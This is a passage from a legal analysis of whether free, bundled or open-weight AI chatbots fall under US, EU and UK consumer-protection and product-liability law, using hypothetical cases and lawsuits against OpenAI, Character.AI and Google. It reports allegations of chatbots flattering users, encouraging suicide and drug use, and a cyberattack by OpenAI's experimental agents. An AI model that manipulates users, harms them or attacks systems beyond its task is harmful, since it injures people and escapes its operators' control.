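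California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act defines a consumer much more narrowly, as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services "by purchase or lease". It forbids deception in transactions that result, or are intended to result, in a sale or lease to a consumer. The user in case A has bought nothing. A person who tried the free version while deciding whether to subscribe would have a slightly better argument for coverage, because "seeks" covers shoppers who have not yet paid.

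The state's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, even if nothing was purchased. Since 2004, however, a private claimant must have "lost money or property" as a result of the practice. The law does not specify who must have received the money, although the condition often works as a requirement of payment when users complain about privacy. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that a claimant can meet the condition in many ways, including by having to spend money that would otherwise have been unnecessary. A taxpayer who paid $8,000 in penalties and fees could therefore meet it, as could a patient with hospital bills, if each can connect the loss to the company's deception.

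Neither of them could then recover damages under the law. A private claimant can obtain an injunction (a court order to stop the practice) or restitution (the return of money or property that the defendant took from the claimant). The company in case A took no money from either of them.

Organisations can sometimes sue more easily than the people who were harmed. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an association had lost money or property when it diverted staff time to counter an insurer's policy. Four non-profits have since sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the dangers of advanced AI, seeking only an injunction (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). If they can show they spent resources in response to the companies' conduct, it will not matter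 whether they ever paid for a chatbot.

A Texas statute lets the attorney general act against deception in "trade" or "commerce", which includes advertising and distributing a service. To sue under the same statute, a private claimant must be a "consumer", which it defines by purchase or lease. The attorney general may therefore be able to sue over a free chatbot even when its users cannot.

### Whether users pay with data or attention

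Where a statute requires a purchase or a loss, a user of a free service can make the obvious argument that they gave personal data in exchange for it. American courts have disagreed about whether this is enough.

In *In re Facebook Privacy Litigation* (2011), users complained that Facebook had passed their personal information to advertisers. A federal court in California found no legal support for treating the information as a form of payment, so it rejected their claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. It also rejected their Unfair Competition Law claim, because they had not lost money or property. In 2014 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed that the Unfair Competition Law claim failed. But it revived the claims for breach of contract and fraud, because the users had alleged that their information lost some of its sales value, which could count as a loss for those claims.

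Later decisions have been more favourable to users. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2021), which concerned the free Chrome browser, a federal court in the same district held that users who lose control of their personal information can have suffered an economic loss under the Unfair Competition Law. The court reached the same conclusion in *Brown v. Google* (2021), which concerned the browser's private mode. It helped the users that companies pay people for browsing data, which gives the data a market price. Both rulings came at the pleading stage, so the users still had to prove what their data was worth.

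An Indiana case against TikTok dealt more directly with the lack of a price. The state sued under its Deceptive Consumer Sales Act, which applies to a "consumer transaction". TikTok argued that downloading a free app is not one, and in 2023 a trial judge agreed and dismissed the case. The Indiana Court of Appeals reversed in 2024. It held that TikTok gives people access to its videos in exchange for their data, and that this exchange is a consumer transaction.

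The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. Indiana's definition covers sales, leases and any "other disposition" of a service, which leaves room for an exchange of data. Statutes limited to a "purchase or lease" leave much less room. A provider that trains on its users' chats will therefore probably lose the argument that its free service falls outside the broader statutes, but it has a good chance under the narrower ones.

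Even in California, a user who wins the argument may gain little. Most cases that accept data as property are about the misuse of data, so the misuse is both the wrong and the loss. The patient, however, is complaining about a wrong answer. To use the data theory, the patient would have to argue that the company's false claims about safety persuaded them to hand over their chats, and would then be entitled to the value of the chats, not the cost of the injury.

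Attention is even harder to treat as payment. A person can sell their browsing history, but someone who looks at an advertisement does not obviously lose any property. If a court ordered a provider to hand back what it earned from a free user's attention, the sum would be tiny. For ChatGPT, it would be less than a dollar a year.

### Public enforcement

Public officials avoid most of these difficulties because they do not have to show that they bought or lost anything themselves. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", and a free service easily meets that condition. In 2019 Facebook, whose users did not pay for its social network, agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier privacy order. In September 2025 the Commission also opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, as Bloomberg Government's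 *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports.

The Commission generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5, and private individuals cannot sue under the Act. The Commission has authority only over corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. The federal Act therefore does not cover a genuine charity like the group in case C, although Florida's Act may well do so.

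Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance. The complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT "operates in a limited format without payment". It quotes the Act's definition of trade or commerce in section 501.203(8) and alleges that OpenAI meets it by advertising ChatGPT in Florida and providing it in exchange "for both monetary payment and valuable consumer data".

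Florida probably didn't need the allegation about data, since providing a service is enough under the definition. It may have included the allegation as a fallback. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT trains on conversations by default and that OpenAI starts collecting data as soon as a person begins chatting, before they have an account or have seen the terms. If this is true, even a visitor who never signs up has given the company something.

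One of the four counts borrows from the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, whose own commerciality test is whether an operator's online service is run for commercial purposes. In the first procedural dispute, OpenAI moved the case to federal court because of the references to this law, and Florida asked the judge on 10 July to send it back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

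The eight states that sued on 14 October 2026 were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states have the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, the core allegation is that OpenAI broke each state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia rely on their states' consumer fraud acts. Some states add other claims, such as Montana's under its privacy law and Iowa's about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

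A state can more easily show that a free chatbot is commercial if it bases its case on marketing, because many state statutes treat advertising itself as trade or commerce. The state can then rely on what the company told the public and need not show that any particular user paid. But the statutes vary. Kansas defines a consumer transaction as a sale, lease or other disposition "for value", or a solicitation for one. An advertisement for a paid plan is such a solicitation, but a free conversation is a consumer transaction only if the user's data or attention counts as "value".

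More states followed. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer-protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Oregon announced a $2.035 billion action on 17 November (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026). California's complaint, also filed in November, relies on the Unfair Competition Law but concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents in July rather than anything ChatGPT told a user (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

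### Penalties and the missing defence

Florida asks for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The eight states seek up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). That is probably the highest limit in any of the laws they invoke, since Arizona's general consumer statute has a limit of $10,000. Oregon's limit is $25,000 for a wilful violation, so the $2.035 billion would represent 81,400 violations if it consisted entirely of penalties at that rate. California's Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500.

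States are seeking other remedies besides money. In September, Florida asked for a court order to halt ChatGPT's development (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The eight states also want OpenAI to delete user data.

OpenAI does not appear to have argued so far that these laws cannot apply because ChatGPT is free. Its public reply to the eight states, which appears in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), was about parental controls and other protections. In three private lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it is not liable for a third party's crime and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The main defences in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* were similar. The app in that case was free, with a premium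 version at $9.99 a month, but the defendants relied chiefly on freedom of speech and on the claim that the app was not a product, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida records. (The boy who died had upgraded to the premium version, so the case would have been a poor test of the point anyway.)

Some claimants seem to think that payment helps their case. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* reports that the owner alleged the company should have known that "paying users" would rely on its answers.

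Free use would be weak as a complete defence to a state lawsuit, because ChatGPT has paying users in every state and OpenAI advertises to everyone. It could be more useful for reducing the number of violations. Suppose a court counted one violation per user, at $10,000 each. A million users would then mean a maximum penalty of $10 billion. If only a disposition "for value" counted, and the court did not accept data as value, the maximum would fall to about $830 million, because roughly one user in twelve pays. Neither figure is a forecast, because courts have wide discretion over how to count violations and rarely impose the maximum. But TikTok's early success in Indiana shows that a judge can accept the argument, and the sums are large enough to give OpenAI's lawyers good reason to try it.

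### What the patient and the taxpayer could recover

The table leaves out negligence, which has no commerciality test, and negligent misrepresentation, which usually requires the speaker to have a pecuniary interest in the matter.

| Claim | Case A: patient who lost $60,000 | Case A: taxpayer who lost $8,000 | Case C: either user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The full loss, if the chatbot is a defective product | Nothing, because there is no physical harm | Probably nothing, because the group is not a commercial distributor |
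| Warranty under the Uniform Commercial Code | Probably nothing without a sale | Probably nothing without a sale | Probably nothing without a sale |
| Florida's consumer statute | Nothing, because it excludes personal injury | Little, because it leaves out consequential loss | The same limits, although a non-profit can be in trade or commerce |
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Nothing without a purchase or lease | Nothing without a purchase or lease | Nothing without a purchase or lease |
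| California's Unfair Competition Law | An injunction, but no damages | An injunction, but no damages | At most an injunction, if publishing the model is a business practice |

Only strict product liability could compensate the patient in full, and the lack of a price is a minor obstacle to that claim if the company runs advertisements and sells a paid plan. The taxpayer has no good claim under any of these rules, and a paid subscription would change that only in some states. In California, it would allow a claim for damages under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, so paying $20 for one month could decide whether a claim for $8,000 is possible. In Florida, it would add little more than a claim for the value of the subscription.

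The group in case C faces its greatest legal risk from a state attorney general. If it told the public that its model gave safe medical answers when it knew otherwise, Florida could seek penalties even though nobody had paid for the model. Publishing the same model with an accurate warning would give the state much weaker grounds for a claim.

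## Deciding whether the chatbot is a product, a service or information

The patient in case A can probably show that the company supplies its chatbot commercially, even though the patient paid nothing. Strict liability also requires the chatbot to be a product. Under section 19 of the Third Restatement, services are not products even when a business provides them, and American courts have long refused to treat ideas and information as products. A patient harmed by a service has to prove that the provider was careless, and one harmed by published information often loses even with that proof, because publishers generally have no duty to check what they publish.

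For design defects, strict liability and negligence are similar. Under strict liability, the patient usually has to show that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, or that a safer design was practical, and much of the same evidence would also show carelessness. But strict liability still helps the patient, because the company can't defend itself by showing that it took care. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who proves that the design caused the injury can also require the maker to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This could matter a great deal to a patient who cannot see how the company trained its model.

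### Books, flight charts and a newspaper's health tip

The best-known American case about dangerous information is *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit treated the printed book as a product, but not the ideas in it, because it feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also rejected the negligence claim because the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy.

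Ten years earlier, the same court had treated a flight chart as a product, in *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981). A plane had crashed near Las Vegas in 1964, killing all 29 people on board, while its crew was relying on Jeppesen's chart for the approach. The chart showed the approach in two drawings, one from above and one from the side. They seemed to have the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. The written figures were correct, but the way the chart presented them was defective.

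In *Winter*, the court explained the difference by comparing a flight chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce. That remark was not part of the decision, but it helps a claimant suing over a chatbot.

Another explanation in the commentary to the Third Restatement is that a false statement on a chart is unambiguously false and so resembles an ordinary defect. The commentary still prefers to treat such errors as misrepresentation. Whether two drugs are safe together often has a clear answer, so the patient's case is closer to the flight chart than a complaint about a chatbot's views on marriage would be.

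In *VI v Krone* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing an incorrect health tip was not a defective product under the 1985 directive. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction and claimed €4,400. The Court held that a defect has to lie in the product's own characteristics, and it regarded the advice as a service unrelated to the characteristics of the printed newspaper.

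This reasoning does not apply well to chatbots. The newspaper would still have been a newspaper if it had printed a crossword instead of the tip. But a chatbot exists to give answers, so a tendency to give dangerous ones looks like a characteristic of the product itself.

An American decision about free software is more helpful to providers. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued after a man released before trial allegedly murdered her son. Her claim concerned a risk-scoring tool, developed by a charitable foundation, that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the tool was not a product, partly because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and partly because information and recommendations are not products. The opinion is not binding precedent, but the group in case C could use both arguments.

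### The ruling in Garcia

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) appears to be the first American ruling on whether a modern chatbot is a product. The case concerned Character A.I., an app where users chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III began using the free version in April 2023, when he was 14, and later upgraded, talking mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months and that he killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

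The defendants, who included Google, argued that the app was a service. Florida's courts have adopted section 402A of the Second Restatement, which gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida therefore looked at how other courts had treated software, and relied mainly on the reasoning in two cases about apps.

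In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that a defect in the ride company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from the app and not from any idea it expressed. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a magistrate judge took a similar view of a dating app. The claimant objected to the company's own choices, such as having no age checks and showing the nearest users first, and not to what other users had written. Neither decision carries much weight, because *Brookes* comes from a trial court and the parties ended *T.V.* before any judge adopted the magistrate judge's recommendation.

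Garcia complained about the app's content, including sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Her complaints about its design were that it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. On 21 May 2025 the court held that the app was a product for her claims arising from defects in the app, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions within it.

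The mannerisms are the feature that matters most for other chatbots, because they consist of words. According to Garcia, the characters stuttered and typed things like "Uhm" and "Heh" to seem human. By treating these mannerisms as design, the court implied that a chatbot's general way of writing can be a design choice even if a particular sentence is not. It also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. Taken literally, this reasoning would leave nothing to count as content, because no conversation on any app is possible without the app's design.

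Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* rejects the distinction. Goldman, a law professor, argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, that designing an app is a form of expression, and that product liability should cover only physical goods. The first objection is convincing for the mannerisms but much less so for age checks, because a court can decide whether an app should have asked for a user's age without reading any conversations.

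Price played no part in the court's analysis of whether the app was a product. The court recorded that the app was free and that Sewell later paid, but it did not separate the months before he upgraded from the months after. It came closest to considering price when it quoted a passage from *T.V.* that lists Grindr's revenue and profits among the relevant facts, but a free app can produce both. Money mattered only to Garcia's separate claim for unjust enrichment, where she relied on Sewell's personal data as well as his subscription fees. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the court would not say at that stage that access to the app was an adequate return for the data.

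The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or an appeals court could review this pleading-stage ruling.

### Free social media platforms

Most of the related cases are against social media companies, whose users also pay nothing. The most detailed analysis is Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's November 2023 ruling in the federal litigation over teenage addiction. The companies had argued that a platform is a service, while the claimants argued that it is a product. Gonzalez Rogers refused to classify whole platforms and considered each alleged defect separately, asking whether it resembled a feature of a physical object or was closer to an idea.

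Several features passed this test, including weak parental controls, missing age checks and the lack of tools for users to limit their own use. Physical products have similar safeguards, such as child-resistant caps on medicine bottles and timers on ovens, which people don't usually think of as forms of expression. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as applying the same approach, which it calls function-focused and design-centred, to a standalone AI system.

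California's state courts have been less willing to treat online platforms as products. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (March 2023), which arose from the murder of a federal security officer, a trial court found Facebook more like a service than a product because it connects its users. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in *Garcia* that the California court did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms might be products. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court went further in the *Social Media Cases* (2023), dismissing the strict liability claims of hundreds of young users against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. She thought a doctrine developed for mass-produced physical goods was poorly suited to harm that depends on how each person uses a platform. She allowed the users' negligence claims to continue.

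One of those claims reached a jury. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms and had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation, for which it held Meta 70% responsible, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

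The jury did not decide whether Instagram or YouTube is a product, because Kuhl had already removed strict liability from the case. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls the verdict a landmark but still argues that California should treat platform features as products. The verdict is encouraging for the patient in case A because it shows that a company can lose a large claim over the design of a free service, even when the court refuses to call the service a product, if the claimant can prove carelessness.

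Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than on social media. On Instagram, the company builds the platform and other people write most of the posts, so a court can often tell design from content by asking who made each. That question is less helpful for a chatbot, because the provider designs the system that produces the text. Age checks and parental controls are still easy to separate from the text, but they are irrelevant to an adult who asked about a painkiller.

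### Whether any court has ruled on ChatGPT

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation over one of ChatGPT's answers, but that case did not concern product liability.

A San Francisco court could decide whether ChatGPT is a product. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve lawsuits from around California as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). Courts name coordinated cases after what the claimants allege, so the title does not settle the question. Murphy's order dealt only with where and how the cases should proceed, and it suspended all challenges to the claims until another judge took over.

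The number of claims has grown since. In July, the claimants' lawyers told the court that the total might soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

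The claimants have clearly written their cases with the distinction between design and content in mind. Their request to coordinate the cases lists design features, rather than particular statements, that they say make ChatGPT dangerous: a persistent memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, a push to keep conversations going, and availability at all hours. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that in one case, Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. California lets claimants prove a design defect this way instead of by weighing risks against benefits.

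A ruling in a related federal case is easy to misread. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the federal case or pause it until the state case was over. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026.

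Seeborg decided only that the state case might not resolve every issue in the federal one. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he pointed out, for example, that a chatbot might encourage violence against others without encouraging self-harm to the same extent. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, although the estate's claims include strict liability for defective design. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists the ruling on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which could be mistaken for a victory on the substance.

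OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to rule on that point in the three suits over the shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360. In another motion, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The court may find *Garcia* persuasive but does not have to follow it. It could also dismiss the suits without deciding what ChatGPT is, for instance by finding that the gunman's decision to shoot broke the causal link between ChatGPT and the harm. A patient who took a pill because they believed a chatbot's answer would not face that difficulty.

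Google has made a similar argument about Gemini. Joel Gavalas sued the company in March 2026, alleging that the chatbot had drawn his son into delusions that ended in suicide (O'Brien, 2026). Google replied in May that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

This argument has some merit, because a court that examines one factory-made kettle learns about all the identical ones, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently for two users. However, the model behind those answers is standard. The provider builds it, tests it, gives it a version number and releases it to millions of people, none of whom can inspect it. These are the usual reasons for holding the makers of mass-produced goods strictly liable, and they apply at least as well to a model. A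 court could reasonably accept that each answer is unique and still find that the system has a defect.

### The European directive and the AI LEAD Act

European legislators have settled part of this dispute. Software is a product under the new Product Liability Directive, and under recital 13 this includes AI systems, whether the software runs on the user's device or on the provider's servers. A provider in the European Union therefore cannot rely on the argument that a hosted chatbot is a service. The same recital excludes information, so product liability rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as media files and e-books, or to the mere source code of software.

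The recital does not clearly classify a generated answer. An e-book is information and an AI system is a product, but the answer is information that an AI system produces. A provider will cite *Krone* and argue that the patient relied on advice. The patient can reply that the exclusion covers the content of files, which exist before anyone opens them, and that no file contained this answer until the chatbot wrote it. The patient probably has the better argument. An AI system that only produces text can hardly injure anyone except through that text, so if every answer were mere information, the directive's express inclusion of AI systems would have little effect on chatbots.

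US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a similar rule in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design and failure to warn. It would also cover financial injury, which could give the taxpayer who lost $8,000 a claim that ordinary product liability law does not. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

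Even if Congress passed the bill, courts would have to distinguish a defective system from a false statement. Classifying the chatbot as a product would rule out the argument that it is a service, but constitutional protection of speech would still limit liability for the information it gives.

### Whether the painkiller answer is content or a design defect

Courts may soon have to decide whether a chatbot's answers about drugs are a product, a service or information. In May 2026 the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach" and failed to warn him about lethal combinations (Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). A Florida pastor has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary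 embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

The company in case A would start with *Winter*. It would argue that the patient was injured by believing a false sentence, and that a publisher would not be strictly liable for a book containing the same sentence. If the chatbot had said "no" instead of "yes", with nothing else changed, there would have been no injury. To show that the patient's claim depends entirely on the meaning of the answer, the company would take each feature the complaint blames for the harm and try to show that blaming it is only another way of saying the answer was wrong.

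The company could also point out that a book has a production process too, and that the readers in *Winter* might have called the lack of fact-checking a design defect. The Ninth Circuit did not allow even a negligence claim on that basis. If a failure to check facts were enough to turn information into a product, publishers of medical encyclopedias would be strictly liable for every error.

The patient would reply that the publisher in *Winter* distributed somebody else's views, while nobody held or expressed the view that these drugs are safe together. The chatbot calculated its answer from the patient's question, much as a navigation device calculates a route. If the device directs a driver onto a railway line, few people would call the instruction an idea that the maker wished to share. The patient would argue that the same is true of a "yes" that the company never knew about and would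 have wanted to prevent.

This reply is strongest for questions with a single correct answer. It is weaker where the chatbot repeats or summarises an article that a person wrote, because the error may then be the author's. A claimant would therefore want to know whether the chatbot found the answer in a source, and the provider's records may be the only way to find out.

A company that calls its chatbot's answers expression may also weaken its position in defamation cases. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a defamation claim over false accusations that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had allegedly made against him, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. Defamation concerns statements, so the more firmly a provider insists that an answer is a statement rather than a product's output, the easier it is to ask whether the provider made that statement.

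Neither side can win with analogies alone. Under the approach in *Garcia*, the patient needs to identify a design choice that somebody could describe and change without first deciding what the chatbot should say about these two drugs. The table gives four hypothetical candidates. The last resembles an allegation in the Nelson case, where the parents say that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged, according to PPC Land (2026).

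| Design choice that the patient could attack | Evidence that the patient would need | The company's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers questions about drug combinations without consulting a database of interactions | A suitable database existed, connecting it was practical, and it listed this combination | A duty to consult a database is a duty to publish accurate information |
| Training rewarded confident answers more than admissions of doubt | Training records, and tests showing that the chatbot is often wrong when it sounds certain | Tone is part of expression, and all current models have this fault to some degree |
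| The chatbot does not ask about dose, age or other medicines before it answers | A pharmacist's opinion that these questions matter, and tests in which asking them changed the answer | The patient could have volunteered the details, and the answer might have been the same |
| The company weakened a safeguard that an earlier version had | Internal documents, and a comparison of the two versions on the same questions | The earlier version refused too many harmless questions |

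The missing database check is probably the patient's best candidate for a design defect, because a court can describe it without referring to any particular answer, and it has an obvious physical counterpart, a warning light. The confident tone is harder to classify, although *Garcia* suggests that a way of writing can count as design.

The patient must then prove that the different design would have prevented this particular injury. Statistical tests can help. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert puts the patient's question to the same version of the chatbot 10,000 times, and it wrongly approves the combination 200 times. With a database check, it does so 40 times. The check prevents 80% of the errors, so it would probably have prevented the one that injured the patient. The usual civil standard is that something is more likely than not, so in this simple model the patient meets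 it only if the check prevents more than half of the errors.

The calculation assumes that the check causes no new errors and that the patient's wording was typical. It also requires access to the version of the model that gave the answer. Providers replace their models often, so if a patient waits two years to sue, that version may no longer be publicly available. A lawyer would ask the company to preserve it as soon as a claim seemed likely.

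Because a chatbot's answers vary randomly, claimants might also allege a manufacturing defect. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, the wrong answer looks more like the one bottle in a batch that contains broken glass than like a bad design. This claim is attractive to claimants because they need not propose a better design. But the bottle is itself a product, and the comparison works only if the individual answer is one too. Under *Winter* and *Krone*, it is not. This may explain why claimants against OpenAI concentrate on design and warnings. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is typical in listing strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn, followed by the same two claims in negligence.

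The warning claim avoids part of the problem because a court need not treat the chatbot's answer as the defect. The patient can accept that the answer was information and argue that the company should have warned users about a known limit of the system, that it makes mistakes about drug interactions. The patient would have to prove that the company gave no adequate warning and that a better one would have changed what the patient did. Most chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes, and the two sides would argue about whether that is enough for a question about medicines.

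European law makes this stage easier for the patient. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the provider does not comply, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Asking a chatbot about painkillers is foreseeable use, but it is less clear whether one fluent but false sentence is an "obvious malfunction", because the chatbot was working as it normally does. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

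On the evidence so far, an American patient who alleges only that the answer was wrong will probably lose the strict liability claim. A patient who can point to a missing safeguard has a reasonable chance of getting past the pleading stage in a court that follows *Garcia*, but a poor chance before a judge who agrees with Kuhl. The patient would have a better chance in an EU country that has transposed the directive than in either court.

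The distinction also affects cases B and C. The group in case C would find it hard to call its model a service, since it only publishes a file. But a model's weights are only one part of a working chatbot. A database check or a screen that asks about other medicines would belong to the surrounding software, which the user set up at home. The patient would therefore have to show that the defect was in the training, and the group could still argue that it supplied nothing commercially.

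In case B, the software company sells its office programs to the public as a standard package, so it will have difficulty arguing that the assistant inside them is a personal service. It has a better argument if it bought the model from another firm, because that firm may have made the design choice the patient is challenging.

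## Working out who is responsible when the chatbot is bundled or built on another firm's model

The user in case B pays a software company every month for office programs, and the company has added an AI assistant to them without raising the price. If the assistant gives a wrong answer, the company can argue that nobody paid for the assistant. If the company bought the underlying model from another firm, it can also argue that the other firm is to blame. A court has to consider these arguments separately, because even if the user paid for the assistant, they may still have to work out which company is liable for the model.

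### Whether the subscription pays for the assistant

The price of the bundle hardly matters under the EU's Product Liability Directive, because a company that adds an assistant to software it sells is clearly engaged in a commercial activity. Price matters more in the United Kingdom, where the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives people who pay for digital content rights that users of free content lack.

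Section 33(2) extends those rights to free content if the trader supplies it with goods, services or other digital content that the consumer pays for, and if the free content is not generally available to people who have paid nothing. The official *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Commentary on Sections* (2015) gives the example of free software that comes with a paid-for magazine, and *The Consumer Rights Act*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, uses free antivirus software that comes with a new computer.

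The assistant in case B meets the first condition, but it may fail the second if the company also offers it to everyone on a free website. Subscribers would then lose rights because other people can use the assistant for free. A subscriber could argue that the version inside the spreadsheet is different from the one on the website because it can read the user's files.

The user may not need section 33(2), because the office programs are digital content that the user pays for. Under section 40, if the contract allows the trader to modify such content, the modified version must still meet the Act's standards, which include safety as an aspect of quality under section 34. The update that switched on the assistant was a modification, so the assistant is arguably part of the paid programs.

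Section 39 may apply these standards to each answer. It covers a "processing facility" through which a trader receives digital content from the consumer and sends digital content back. What the trader sends back must be of satisfactory quality each time. A hosted assistant fits this wording well, although Parliament probably had online games in mind. No court appears to have considered the point.

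The Act's own remedies are repair, replacement and a price reduction, but section 42 also allows a consumer to claim damages. The patient could claim for the injury, and the taxpayer for the $8,000. They would still have to show the assistant was worse than a reasonable person would accept, and a reasonable person may not expect an AI assistant to be right every time.

A warning about the flaw can defeat the claim only if the company drew it specifically to the user's attention before the user made the contract. In case B the user subscribed before the assistant was added, so a notice that arrived with the update came too late, unless each monthly renewal counts as a new contract.

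### What Microsoft charged for Copilot

Microsoft did something similar when it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365, but also raised the price. In Australia, a Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year (45%) and a Family plan from A$139 to A$179 (29%), according to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). The ACCC, the national consumer regulator, sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in October 2025.

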